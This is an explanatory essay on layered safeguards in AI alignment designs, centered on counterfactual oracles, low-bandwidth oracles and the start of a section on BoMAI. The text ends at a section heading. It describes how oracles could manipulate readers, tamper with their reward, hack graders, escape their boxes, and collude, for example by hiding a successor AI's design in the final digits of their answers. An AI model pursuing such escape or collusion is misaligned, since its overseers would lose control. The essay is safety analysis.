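# Redundant safeguards in AI alignment proposals: when they add protection and when they obscure the reasoning

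## What several safeguards can and cannot add

Many proposals for safe artificial intelligence combine several safeguards so that safety survives the failure of some of them. Engineers call this defense in depth. For example, suppose designers build an oracle, an AI system that is only permitted to answer questions. They box it, meaning that they isolate it from the outside world except through a restricted channel for questions and answers. They also shut it down after each answer, give it a reward of zero whenever a person reads the answer, and reset it before the next question, wiping everything it had stored. Which of these safeguards protect people?

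How much protection the four safeguards add depends on the danger. If the worry is that the oracle will write something to manipulate its reader, only the zero reward can help. The box still lets the answer out, and the shutdown and the reset happen after the reader already has it. The zero reward helps if the oracle really does pursue reward, because no reaction from the reader can then earn it anything. A design known as the counterfactual oracle builds on this idea.

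Now suppose the worry is that the oracle will pursue a plan over many questions, using each answer to prepare for the next. The shutdown and the reset could both disrupt such a plan, but how much each adds depends on details that the list leaves out. If the shutdown saves the oracle's memory and the next session loads it again, the shutdown achieves nothing without the reset. The designers may also assume that the oracle is an episodic (or myopic) agent, one that cares only about reward in the current episode. If each question is its own episode, such an agent has no motive for a long plan, so the shutdown and the reset add no protection against one. The shutdown also requires some corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resistance. If the oracle can talk its operators out of pressing the switch, the shutdown offers no protection.

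### Redundancy, diversity and common-mode failure

The phrase "defense in depth" is older than nuclear power, the industry that did most to spread it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history page *Defense in Depth* traces it to the First World War, when the French and German armies stopped relying on a single front line and dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points. The meaning has changed since, even within the commission. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) concede that people have not always used or defined the term consistently.

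Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same safety job. Diversity means making redundant components differ in design, so that one fault is less likely to defeat them all. The NRC (2016) explains both with water pumps. A plant with several pumps has redundancy. Separate piping and compartments make the pumps more independent. If electric motors drive some pumps and steam drives the rest, the plant also has diversity, and a fault in the motors leaves the steam pumps running.

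Safeguards that differ in one respect can still share a weakness in another. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* describes someone afraid of oversleeping who sets several clock radios, some to buzz and some to play different stations, but plugs them all into the wall, so one power cut silences them all. That is a common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail together from one shared cause. Many engineers would call it a common-cause failure and keep "common mode" for components that fail in the same way. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, show the difference with a radiotherapy clinic that adds a second physicist to check each treatment plan. If the clinic is overloaded, both physicists work under the same time pressure (the common cause) and may overlook the same critical item (the common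 mode).

The best-known picture of layered defenses, from the psychologist James Reason's *Human error* (2000), treats each layer as a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes open, close and move, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, builders and managers introduced earlier, and they can lie dormant for years. They are natural candidates for shared causes, because one bad training program or mistaken design assumption can open holes in several slices at once.

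The Swiss cheese model makes shared weaknesses easy to miss because it suggests slices cut from different cheeses, with holes that line up by bad luck. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) notes that the model emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action. This makes it an awkward fit for an AI system that might search for the holes. Perneger also asked 85 people who said they knew the model well how, in its terms, to make a health care system safer. Seventy-six chose plugging a hole, but only 27 chose adding a slice, which Perneger scored as equally correct. The other 58 had a defensible reason not to choose it, since a new slice adds no protection if its holes are in the same places as the old ones, though they may instead have misread the metaphor.

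### Backup, joint requirement and restatement

The number of safeguards also doesn't show how they depend on one another. Some are backups, which still protect if another safeguard fails. Two locked doors across the same corridor are backups, because an intruder has to get through both. Others are joint requirements, which protect only if all of them work. Locks on the front and back doors of a house are joint requirements, because an intruder needs only one way in. For a boxed oracle, blocking the network cable and blocking radio signals are joint requirements if either channel would give it a way out.

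A restatement is a mechanism that, under the design's own assumptions, has the same effect as another mechanism already in the design. Suppose the designers of an episodic oracle announce that it will receive no reward tomorrow for anything it does today. They already assume that the oracle ignores tomorrow's reward, so the announcement describes the same protection again.

Engineers represent the first two relations with fault trees, diagrams that use logic gates to trace a system's failure back to the failures of its parts. *Fault Tree Reliability Analysis via Squarefree Polynomials* defines these gates formally. Backups belong under an AND gate, which registers a failure only when everything below it has failed. Joint requirements belong under an OR gate, which registers a failure when anything below it has failed. Restatement has no gate of its own, and engineers drawing an accurate tree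 would show the two mechanisms as one event.

The difference in numbers is large. Take four safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and let the failures be independent, so that the failure of one makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. If the four are backups, all of them must fail before anyone comes to harm:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

If the design requires all four, it works only when every one of them works, and the chance of failure is

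1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 1 − 0.6561 ≈ 0.34

Four safeguards that each fail one time in ten can produce very different overall failure rates. If any one of them is enough to prevent failure and they fail independently, the design fails once in ten thousand uses. If three merely restate the first, the chance of failure stays at 0.1. If all four must work and they fail independently, the chance is about 0.34. Each safeguard is still necessary in that last case, just as a house with two doors needs a lock on both. But it shouldn't be counted as extra protection for what the others cover, since a lock on the back door doesn't make the front door more secure.

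Real designs mix these relations. With two exits and two independent barriers across each, each exit fails with probability 0.01 and the whole design with probability about 0.02. Backups also tend to depend on something that notices when the first component has failed and brings in the second. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) points out that aircraft makers cannot make this managing part redundant as well, because the copies would need a manager of their own. Two independent backups that each fail one time in ten fail together 1% of the time. If both depend on a switch that fails one time in twenty, the arrangement fails about 6% of the time, mostly because of the switch.

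Whether one safeguard backs up another depends on the kind of failure. In June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight and broke up. By Downer's account, the guidance software had generated a number too big for the system to handle. The computer shut down and passed control to an identical computer, which reached the same result and shut down a few milliseconds later. The second computer was a backup against hardware faults such as a broken wire or a burnt-out chip, but it could only repeat the software fault. Anyone who calls a safeguard a backup should therefore say what it backs up and against which kind of failure.

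### The beta-factor model

The figure of 0.0001 came from multiplying the safeguards' failure rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent. In general, the chance that safeguards A and B both fail is the chance that A fails times the chance that B fails *given that A has failed*. When the two share a weakness, that second chance can be much higher than B's ordinary failure rate. Signoret and Leroy (2020), in *Dependent and Common Cause Failures*, call it an illusion that engineers can reach any level of safety they like by adding enough redundant items.

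Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the point to methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. They imagine ten techniques, each meant to be enough by itself and each failing one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the chance is 0.1 and nine of the ten have contributed nothing. (Correlation has the opposite effect on joint requirements. Four required safeguards that always fail together fail 10% of the time, not 34%.)

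Most real cases lie somewhere between those extremes, and reliability engineers have a simple model for the middle. The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a manual from 1989, describes it as the first model that analysts applied to common-cause events in practical risk studies. Let each component fail with probability *p*. The beta-factor model splits this into two parts. A fraction β of each component's failures comes from shared causes, and whenever a shared cause strikes, it takes out every component in the group. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, consists of private failures that strike one component and leave the others alone. For *m* backups, the chance that all fail is then approximately

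β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*m*

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes every component fail at once, and the second is the probability that all *m* components fail independently. With *p* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, each component has a 0.01 probability of failing from the shared cause and a 0.09 probability of failing independently.

| Number of backups | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 0.1 |
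|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 |

Ten safeguards fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred million times as often as the independent calculation suggests. The second safeguard is well worth having, the third brings a modest gain, and later ones add almost nothing. Each new safeguard multiplies the private term by 0.09 but leaves β*p* unchanged, because by assumption the shared cause disables every safeguard. Only a smaller *p* or β can lower that floor. Adding six safeguards of the same kind to an existing four lowers the failure chance only from 0.0101 to 0.0100, while halving β lowers it to about 0.005.

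Dung and Mai advise that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions. For example, suppose one safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that also fails 10% of the time, but shares half its failures with the first, lowers the overall failure rate to about 5%. Adding an independent safeguard that fails 30% of the time lowers it to 3%.

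Engineers normally estimate β from failure records. If they test two pumps together and their log shows 18 occasions when one pump had failed and one when both had, the standard estimate is 2 × 1 / (18 + 2 × 1) = 0.1. The estimate also depends on the test schedule. If the engineers had tested the pumps on alternate dates, the NRC manual's formula would give about half as much for the same log. Signoret and Leroy report that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, allows for values of β up to 10%, so the figure in the table is at the top of the usual range for hardware. But an AI design that nobody has built has no failure log, and mechanisms that rest on the same assumptions may share a larger fraction of their failures than two pumps do. Researchers have measured this kind of dependence between programs written by separate teams, but not between the safeguards in most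 proposals on paper.

The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component, which the NRC manual notes is not always true in real plants. The manual finds the results reasonably accurate, and slightly pessimistic, for groups of up to three or four components, but too pessimistic for larger groups. For those it recommends models with more parameters, which separately estimate the chance that a cause affecting two components also affects a third, and then a fourth. If both of those chances were one half, a single cause would disable all four safeguards in the example with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, which is still 25 times the figure for independent safeguards. Adding safeguards then lowers the floor, but only to the extent that the shared cause does not affect them.

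For ten pumps, then, 1% is probably too pessimistic. That is less clear for ten mechanisms that all assume, for example, that an oracle cares only about the current episode, because if that assumption is false, it is false for all ten.

### Safeguards as premises

Engineers use redundancy to build reliable machines and, as Downer observes, to *demonstrate* that the machines are reliable, a use that came to matter as much as the first. The US aviation regulator demands that safety-critical parts of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, a level that laboratory tests cannot establish. Engineers can instead calculate the reliability of redundant parts, without further tests, by multiplying the failure probabilities of the individual parts. If tests show that one element fails with probability 0.0001 over some period, the calculated probability that two independent copies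 both fail is 0.00000001.

Redundant safeguards can add protection even when the reasoning based on them is wrong. A Boeing 747 has four engines and can fly relatively safely on one, so the other three are real backups for ordinary engine trouble. The industry inferred that all four failing on the same flight was practically impossible, and it trained pilots to treat any sign of such a failure as an instrument fault. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. They restarted once the aircraft had sunk below the ash, and the crew landed in Jakarta. Having four engines was still sensible, but the industry had wrongly assumed that their failures were independent, and because of that assumption it had taught pilots to disbelieve a warning that could be true.

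The same distinction applies to an AI proposal. A safeguard can make harm less likely without being a premise in the argument that the system is safe, and it can be a necessary premise without making harm less likely. A guard who would probably notice something odd reduces the risk even when no proof mentions the guard. An entire proof may depend on the assumption that the oracle is episodic, but that assumption gives no protection if training produced an oracle that isn't episodic.

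Restatements are mostly harmless in practice, but in an argument they let a reader count one reason as two. For example, a critic who doubts that zero reward removes an oracle's motive to manipulate may be reassured to hear that the oracle also gets shut down and reset, although neither mechanism addresses the objection. Readers also have to check whether each addition works and which steps depend on it. Downer makes a parallel point about hardware, where redundancy adds interacting parts that make the system harder to understand and verify.

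### Ablation

Ablation tests what a safeguard contributes by removing it, in an experiment or in an argument, to see what changes. Researchers could run the oracle without its reset and compare the results, or a reader could strike out the sentence "the oracle is reset" and check whether the conclusion still follows. Removing a joint requirement makes the design fail, removing a backup leaves the system working with less margin, and removing a restatement changes nothing under the design's assumptions.

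Testing a design with one safeguard removed can fail to show what that safeguard adds. If four independent backups each fail one time in ten, removing one raises the chance of failure from 0.0001 to 0.001. A hundred trials would most likely show no failures either way, and a careless experimenter would conclude that the safeguard did nothing. If the other three are disabled, the design fails one time in ten with the safeguard and every time without it, so a few dozen trials are enough to tell the difference. Removing one component at a time can also miss safeguards that substitute for each other. A design that survives without the shutdown, and also survives without the reset, may still fail when both are removed.

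The reader needs to test a proposal by removing its assumptions as well as its mechanisms. While all the designers' assumptions hold, backups and restatements look alike, because removing either causes no visible loss. The difference appears when the reader removes an assumption. Suppose the oracle is not episodic and does care about later sessions. A reset that really wipes its memory may still disrupt a long plan, so it is a backup for that assumption, while the announcement about tomorrow's reward now depends on whether anyone keeps that promise. A designer who finds that the proof does not need the reset can reasonably keep it, but should place it outside the proof and note which failed assumption it covers.

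The argument that the oracle will not give a manipulative answer depends on both the zero reward and the assumption that the oracle pursues reward. It fails if either is removed, but removing the box, the shutdown and the reset would not weaken it.

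## The counterfactual oracle: erasure, zero reward and shutdown

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle, a design meant to be safe and useful however intelligent the oracle is. They assume that the box is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. But they also assume that at least one answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that release brings the greatest possible reward. An oracle that maximizes reward will give that answer.

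Switching the oracle off after every answer, before anyone reads the answer, can remove its motive to influence readers, because nothing they do can then affect its reward. But the oracle also gets no reward for accuracy, so it has no reason to give a useful answer. The counterfactual oracle restores that reason by grading a small random share of the answers and hiding only those from people.

### How the design works

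Suppose an investor asks for a company's profit next quarter, which we can call F. The design then runs as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer, o.
2. A random draw decides whether an erasure event, E, happens. Say the probability is 0.01.
3. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, which ends the episode. Only then does the investor read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the company to report its profit, takes the figure from a source that the designers chose in advance, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Then the episode ends.

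Let I_E equal 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. If R is the reward for accuracy, the oracle's actual reward is

R′ = I_E · R

Natural ways of rewarding accuracy can favor the wrong answer. Suppose the company has a 60% chance of making nothing and a 40% chance of making 100, so its expected profit is 40. If the system penalizes the oracle by the distance between its answer and the actual profit, the best answer is 0, which misses by 40 on average, while an answer of 40 misses by 48. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore use a proper scoring rule, a reward whose expected value is greatest when the oracle reports the expected value of F. Under one such rule, −(F − o)², an answer of 40 scores −2,400 on average and an answer of 0 scores −4,000.

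They give a formula for a whole family of these rules:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

Here g can be any smooth curve that bends upward everywhere. The formula takes the straight line that touches the curve at o and gives that line's height at F. Its average value is the line's height at the expected value of F. The line lies below the curve except where they touch, so the oracle does best by setting o to the expected value of F. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared-error rule again, plus a term, F², that an unread answer cannot affect.

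Now combine the scoring rule with the erasure. Writing 𝔼 for expected value and P(E) for the probability of erasure, the oracle's expected reward is

P(E) · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E) + (1 − P(E)) · 0

The second term is zero whatever the oracle answers, and P(E) only rescales the first. So the best answer is o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected profit *given that nobody reads the prediction*. The oracle is called counterfactual because somebody usually does read it. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating a reader, because its reward is always zero when someone reads the answer.

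The argument needs a grading system that the oracle cannot manipulate, a condition Armstrong and O'Rourke state. It also needs a random draw that the oracle cannot influence. Under the squared-error rule, even a perfect graded answer scores only zero, so an oracle that could affect the draw would do best by avoiding erasure. Adding a large constant to every graded score would instead give it a reason to cause erasure.

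### The 26-company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, company number *i* made 26 − *i*, so profits ran from 25 down to 0. When people saw it, the company made 70% of that figure plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle published a forecast of 6, the company made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and learned only from erasure events.

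They plotted the mean squared error separately for erased episodes and for episodes where people saw the forecast. The error went to zero on the erased episodes but not on the others, because the network was predicting what would have happened if nobody had seen the forecast. If the network has perfectly learned what each company makes when its forecast goes unread, the profit formula implies that a company whose forecast is read will make 30% more than predicted, for example 7.8 instead of 6. Averaged over the 26 companies, the squared error on those episodes should therefore settle at about 19.

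The second error is a drawback of the design. An oracle rewarded for published forecasts could have eliminated it by predicting 10.5 for the company that would otherwise have made 6, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would have been accurate only because publishing it changed the profit. The experiment confirms that training on unread answers teaches the network to predict the profit a company would make if nobody read the forecast. It couldn't test whether the design prevents manipulation by a capable oracle, because this network only turned a company's number into a profit figure and had no model of its readers.

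The design also restricts users to questions about things that the automatic system can measure after an erasure. The question "will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment whenever an erasure happens. If an erasure hides the answer from the users, they also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise, the first oracle might predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, when the users wanted to know what would happen if they read neither. Armstrong and O'Rourke do allow several questions inside one erasure event, with a reward that adds up the scores.

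### The over-engineering objection

In 2019 the design was criticized on an online forum for alignment research. The first objection was that its safety depends on the oracle caring only about its current reward. A sufficiently intelligent oracle would understand that, after its shutdown, an almost identical version of itself will probably face a similar question. If it wants that version to succeed, it still has a reason to escape.

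One commenter replied that the zero reward and the shutdown looked like "over-engineering", because designers choose what the system values and can build one that cares only about the current step. The commenter argued that shutting the system down is just a way of specifying that it should maximize only the current reward, which the designers could write into the reward function directly.

Others partly agreed. They accepted that an agent that maximizes a one-step reward, and considers only what its own action causes, has no reason to help its future versions. But one participant couldn't see how a shutdown rule would produce such an agent. If the designers reset everything after each question, the oracle can't learn from experience that a shutdown is coming, so its shortsightedness has to come from what it optimizes.

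The objection is right about the shutdown, at least as far as the proof goes, but wrong about the zero reward. An oracle that cares only about the current step can still manipulate its readers within that step if their reaction affects its score. The commenter suggested another way to prevent this, which might replace the zero reward. Designers could collect data on random predictions, some read and some unread, and then have the agent choose the prediction that best matches what would have happened after a blank answer.

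### Removing each part in turn

Take the zero reward away first, so that the oracle earns its accuracy score on every answer, whether or not anyone reads it. With erasures 1% of the time, the oracle asked about the company that would have made 6 now maximizes

−0.01 · (6 − o)² − 0.99 · (4.2 + 0.6o − o)²

The best answer moves from 6 to about 10.2, close to the self-confirming forecast of 10.5, even though the oracle in this calculation is perfectly episodic and gives no weight to later rewards. The reward for answers that people read doesn't have to be zero; it only has to be unaffected by the readers' reaction. A fixed reward of 5 for every such answer would give the same best answer as zero.

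There are two ways to remove the erasure. If the system never grades anything, every reward is zero, and the oracle has no motive to manipulate or to be accurate. If the system still grades 1% of the answers but people read those as well, the graded answers can influence the profits they predict, and the best answer becomes 10.5. The design needs both safeguards because the zero reward removes the motive to manipulate in the 99% of episodes that have readers, and the erasure removes it in the 1% that are graded.

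The shutdown is redundant if the oracle cares only about R′ and R′ really is zero whenever people read the answer. But in a real system the reward is a number stored on a computer, and a reader persuaded by the answer might change it while the episode is still open. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads the answer can protect against this tampering, because the system has already recorded the zero and closed the episode.

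Shutdown gives much less protection if the oracle turns out to care about later episodes, because its answer can keep influencing people after the oracle is off. The answer could even contain the source code of a successor, which a reader might be persuaded to run.

The proof doesn't depend on the reset either. The reset is only a backup in case the oracle isn't episodic, and it can't be complete if the oracle learns, because the changes that training made after the last graded answer must be kept for the next episode, and they might carry other information.

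Removing the episodic assumption does the most damage. An oracle that cares about future reward can accept zero reward in this episode to give an answer that changes what happens later. The zero reward and the erasure then stop working as intended, the shutdown comes too late, and the reset is at best a partial obstacle.

### Zero reward or no update

Participants in the forum discussion also raised a practical problem with the zero reward. If erasures are rare, a learning oracle records mostly zeros, with an occasional real score. One participant feared that these records could be so misleading that the oracle would never learn the right answers. Another asked why the designers should record a zero at all instead of skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer.

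Suppose the oracle is choosing between two answers to a recurring question. The grading system would give the better answer 1 and the worse one 0.8, and erasures happen with probability 0.01. Suppose also that the learner can't see the erasure flag, so it can't tell whether a zero means that somebody read the answer or that the answer was wrong.

On average, the better answer then earns 0.01 per trial and the worse one 0.008. The ranking is correct, but the gap is only 0.002 and the rewards are very noisy because nearly all are zero. The variance per trial is 1² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for the better answer and 0.8² × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0063 for the worse. After *n* trials of each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(0.0162 / *n*). The gap equals one standard error when *n* is about 4,000.

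Even that is weak evidence, since the worse answer would still be ahead roughly one time in six. The learner needs about 16,000 trials of each answer for a gap of two standard errors. After only 100 trials of each, the worse answer is ahead about 35% of the time.

If the designers skip the update when people read the answer, the learner receives only real scores. In this simple example, one graded trial of each answer is enough to tell 1 from 0.8, and an answer takes 100 attempts on average to get its first graded trial. Recording zeros instead takes about 40 times as long to reach even the weak one-standard-error result. A learner that can see the flag gets the same benefit as skipping, because it can discard the uninformative zeros itself.

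The zero rewards don't change which answer is best, but they can delay learning so much that a real training run ends with the wrong answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment avoided this problem because their network received no feedback when people saw its forecast. The zero reward makes more sense for an oracle that already understands its situation and plans to maximize reward, since the designers have to specify its reward for every outcome. If a network learns by trial and error, the designers can skip training on episodes in which people see its answer.

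Slow learning could also make the oracle less safe. An untrained oracle gives more or less random answers, and people read 99% of them, so one critic worried that it might produce an escape message by accident. Another participant thought the chance was infinitesimal and saw nothing in the training that would push the oracle toward such messages. That seems right for long messages. If a particular message needs 100 specific bits, a random string matches it about once in 10³⁰ tries, so even if many messages were dangerous, the oracle would be unlikely to produce one by luck. Designers could also train the oracle on past data before anyone reads its answers, then use erasures to keep it up to date.

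### Random selection of training episodes

The skipped update makes the design look much more like ordinary machine learning. Dai (2019) summarizes the comparison in the title *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In supervised learning, a system gives an answer, and training adjusts the system according to how far that answer is from a correct one, called the label. "Online" means that training never stops, so the oracle can adapt when the world changes. An erasure means that the current episode is used for training.

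Dai stresses that the label must be independent of the oracle. People may look at the question while they work out the correct answer, but they mustn't see the oracle's answer, which stays in a protected system until the comparison. This independence prevents self-confirming forecasts. Dai doesn't list the zero reward or the shutdown among the design's essential features, which supports the idea that they belong to one way of describing the design and that a learning system can do without them.

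The random selection comes from Paul Christiano's idea of counterfactual oversight. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes the usual practice of collecting labeled data, training a system and then deploying it. The data may go out of date or contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. He proposes to keep training the deployed system on a random subset of the questions it handles, choosing each one only after the system has handled it. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't behave well on the training questions and differently on the others.

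Christiano expects this to be overkill in most cases. For example, researchers will probably never need cryptographically secure random numbers to pick their training data. The strict version is meant to check that a very robust solution with fairly low overhead exists for extreme cases. If it does, people can probably find something easier for ordinary ones. This is a good way to present a strong safeguard because the reader learns which situations the extra strength is for.

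The guarantee covers the system's typical behavior and is much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose an oracle gives a catastrophic answer to one question in 10,000, and erasures hide one answer in 100. There is a 99% chance that someone will read the first catastrophic answer. The guarantee also doesn't make the answers accurate for people who read them. In the 26-company experiment, the network gave the same forecast for a company whether or not anyone saw it, but the company's profit changed when someone did.

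Dai also lists problems that the counterfactual design leaves unsolved, and calls Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim to have made their oracles "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading. While the oracle is still adapting to a change in the world, it might perform very badly and possibly cause harm. It might believe that it is in a simulation whose operators will one day change its training signal, and give answers that suit those operators. It might predict that a hostile government or AI will seize control of its reward in the real world, and give answers that benefit that future controller. If it can't predict people exactly, its approximation of them might amount to a humanlike agent with non-human values. Training might also produce a system that doesn't pursue the intended goal, a failure of inner alignment.

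Neither the zero reward nor the shutdown could fix any of these problems. The simulation and the hostile takeover both concern the graded episodes, where the oracle expects someone else to decide which answers score well. The zero reward applies only when people read the answer, and by then the oracle has already written it.

### Dai's change of mind

Dai originally wrote that reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) and self-confirming predictions can't happen if the oracle's output in a training episode goes only to a secure system that measures its distance from the label. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. Making the grader very hard to hack raises the same difficulty as boxing, since the designers are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

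Christiano answered that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps that reduce its error, would not optimize for hacking the grader. If the trained network tried to hack it anyway, that would be an inner alignment problem. Dai extended this by comparing two possible networks. One tries to minimize the true distance between its answer and the label, and the other tries to minimize the number the grader reports. They behave identically in every training episode without hacking, so the designers can't tell them apart by their answers and might have to examine how they work inside.

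At first Dai thought that getting the first kind of network would fully answer Turner. Then Dai noticed that this network could also reduce the true distance by changing the *label*, for example by breaking out of its box and making the company's profit match its prediction. The designers need a network that minimizes the true distance while acting as if it had no influence on the label, even if it does. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and thought it would be harder to produce through training than it had first seemed.

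The same discussion bears on whether an episodic reward is enough to produce an episodic oracle. A commenter named Ofer described a training method that scrambles a network's settings whenever it fails in an episode and otherwise leaves them unchanged. The method uses only the result of the current episode, but over a very long run, the networks that survive are the ones whose behavior also leads to success in later episodes. The method could therefore select for the farsightedness that the designers want to avoid.

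Dai replied that gradient descent shouldn't have this effect, because each step moves the network away from sacrificing the current episode for future ones. Ofer agreed, but thought evolutionary methods might still have it. Christiano added that most algorithms in use at the time roughly converge to maximizing reward within each episode. Evan Hubinger was less reassured, because farsighted agents might be simpler or easier for training to find, especially when actions in one episode can affect the next. Gradient descent probably makes an episodic oracle more likely, but that doesn't justify the over-engineering objection's assumption that writing the right reward settles what the system will value.

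### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers, none of which they expect to lead to its release. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

People always read this oracle's answer, so the design needs no erasure. The oracle might pick from a list of companies the one whose shares will do best over the next week, and then receive a reward of

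R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank of the one it picked. The best pick earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The answer can still be self-fulfilling, because naming a company may lead investors to buy its shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The oracle can also help with less clear-cut choices, such as which research project to fund. The users could fund its suggestion together with a randomly chosen project, and reward the oracle according to how much better its suggestion turned out.

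They say it is crucial that this oracle also be episodic. An oracle that maximizes reward over many questions could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together form a dangerous message. Both the short list and the episodic reward are needed, because the list limits what one answer can do and the episodic reward removes the incentive to spread a message over several.

Designers could also combine the two designs by grading a low-bandwidth oracle only on erased answers. Each limit would then protect against a single manipulative message if the other failed, and would do so by a different mechanism. If the zero reward failed and the oracle had a motive to manipulate its reader, it could still choose only from a short list of answers. If that list accidentally included a dangerous answer, the oracle would have no motive to pick it.

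### Cooperation between oracles

A limit on output that works for one oracle can fail when designers use several. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle, there is no problem. If they can't grade either half until they have both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message that gets both oracles released. Even if every answer on a list is safe by itself, a pair of them may not be.

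Counterfactual oracles can interfere with one another's training without planning to. A commenter under Dai's post imagined several groups building oracles to predict the stock market, each with its own random draw for erasure. When one oracle's forecast is erased, the others' forecasts are still public, so it learns from a market they have influenced.

The profit formula from the 26-company experiment shows how bad this could be. Suppose two oracles forecast the company that would have made 6, and each has independent erasures 1% of the time. When the first has an erasure, the second's forecast is usually public and moves the profit. The first learns to predict the result, and the second learns from the first in the same way. If both settle on the same forecast *p*, it has to satisfy

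*p* = 0.99 · (4.2 + 0.6*p*) + 0.01 · 6

which gives about 10.4. Each oracle has a properly working erasure, a zero reward and a shutdown, yet together they get almost all the way to the self-confirming forecast of 10.5. If they shared one draw, so that an erasure hid both forecasts at once, they would both learn to predict 6.

More capable oracles might cooperate deliberately. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, describes acausal trade as a deal between two agents who cannot interact causally. Each does its part because it reasons that the other, thinking similarly, will do the same.

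Suppose two counterfactual oracles each hide in their answer the design for an AI that would make the *other* oracle's predictions come true. The first oracle earns reward only when its answer is erased, and in 99% of those cases people read the second oracle's answer. If they build the AI it describes, the first oracle gets an excellent score. The second oracle benefits in the same way when its answer is erased and the first's is read. They could put the designs in the last few digits of their answers, which would reduce accuracy only slightly. Many low-bandwidth oracles could do something similar by each contributing a few bits to the design of an AI that would reward them all.

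An oracle that considers only what its own answer *causes* would not normally join such a deal, because its answer can't affect what an isolated oracle elsewhere has written. But this protection can fail if the other oracle is certain to write its dangerous message anyway. The AI that results from that message could then control the quantity the first oracle has to predict, and make the most accurate answer a dangerous message too. The first oracle would write it because it was the best prediction. Designers can't rule this out by being careful with their own oracle if someone else is running a less carefully designed one.

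Causal reasoning is not enough to make low-bandwidth oracles safe, even when every oracle uses it. If they answer in turn and can see earlier answers, the first can start a dangerous message knowing that the second will gain by finishing it. To prevent this, they would have to answer at the same time and in isolation. Counterfactual oracles that reason causally avoid this problem because any reward from the message would have to come when people read their answers, and they get no reward in that case.

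One proposed remedy is an oracle that predicts what everyone else would do if it gave a fixed default answer, then chooses its best answer while treating their behavior as settled. Such an oracle would refuse every deal of this kind. But it would have a reason to replace itself with a successor that accepts good deals, so the designers would have to preserve this way of reasoning. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an oracle that ignores both the causal and the acausal effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody yet knows how to make training more likely to produce one.

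A shared erasure draw would also help here, because an erasure would hide every oracle's answer at once and no other oracle's message would reach a reader in the episodes that count. But every operator would have to take part, and the oracles would have to believe that no others existed outside the arrangement.

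## Boxed Myopic AI: a sealed room, short episodes and a special prior

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design in which an operator reads and grades every answer, whereas the counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. BoMAI works in a sealed room, and the operator has to settle the reward for an answer before carrying it outside.

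The design addresses a danger in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to choose actions that bring it high reward. A capable enough learner might do best by overpowering everyone able to interfere, then giving itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. Cohen and colleagues want an unambitious agent, meaning one for which changing the outside world in any particular way would not help it get reward.

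### The room and the four-step argument

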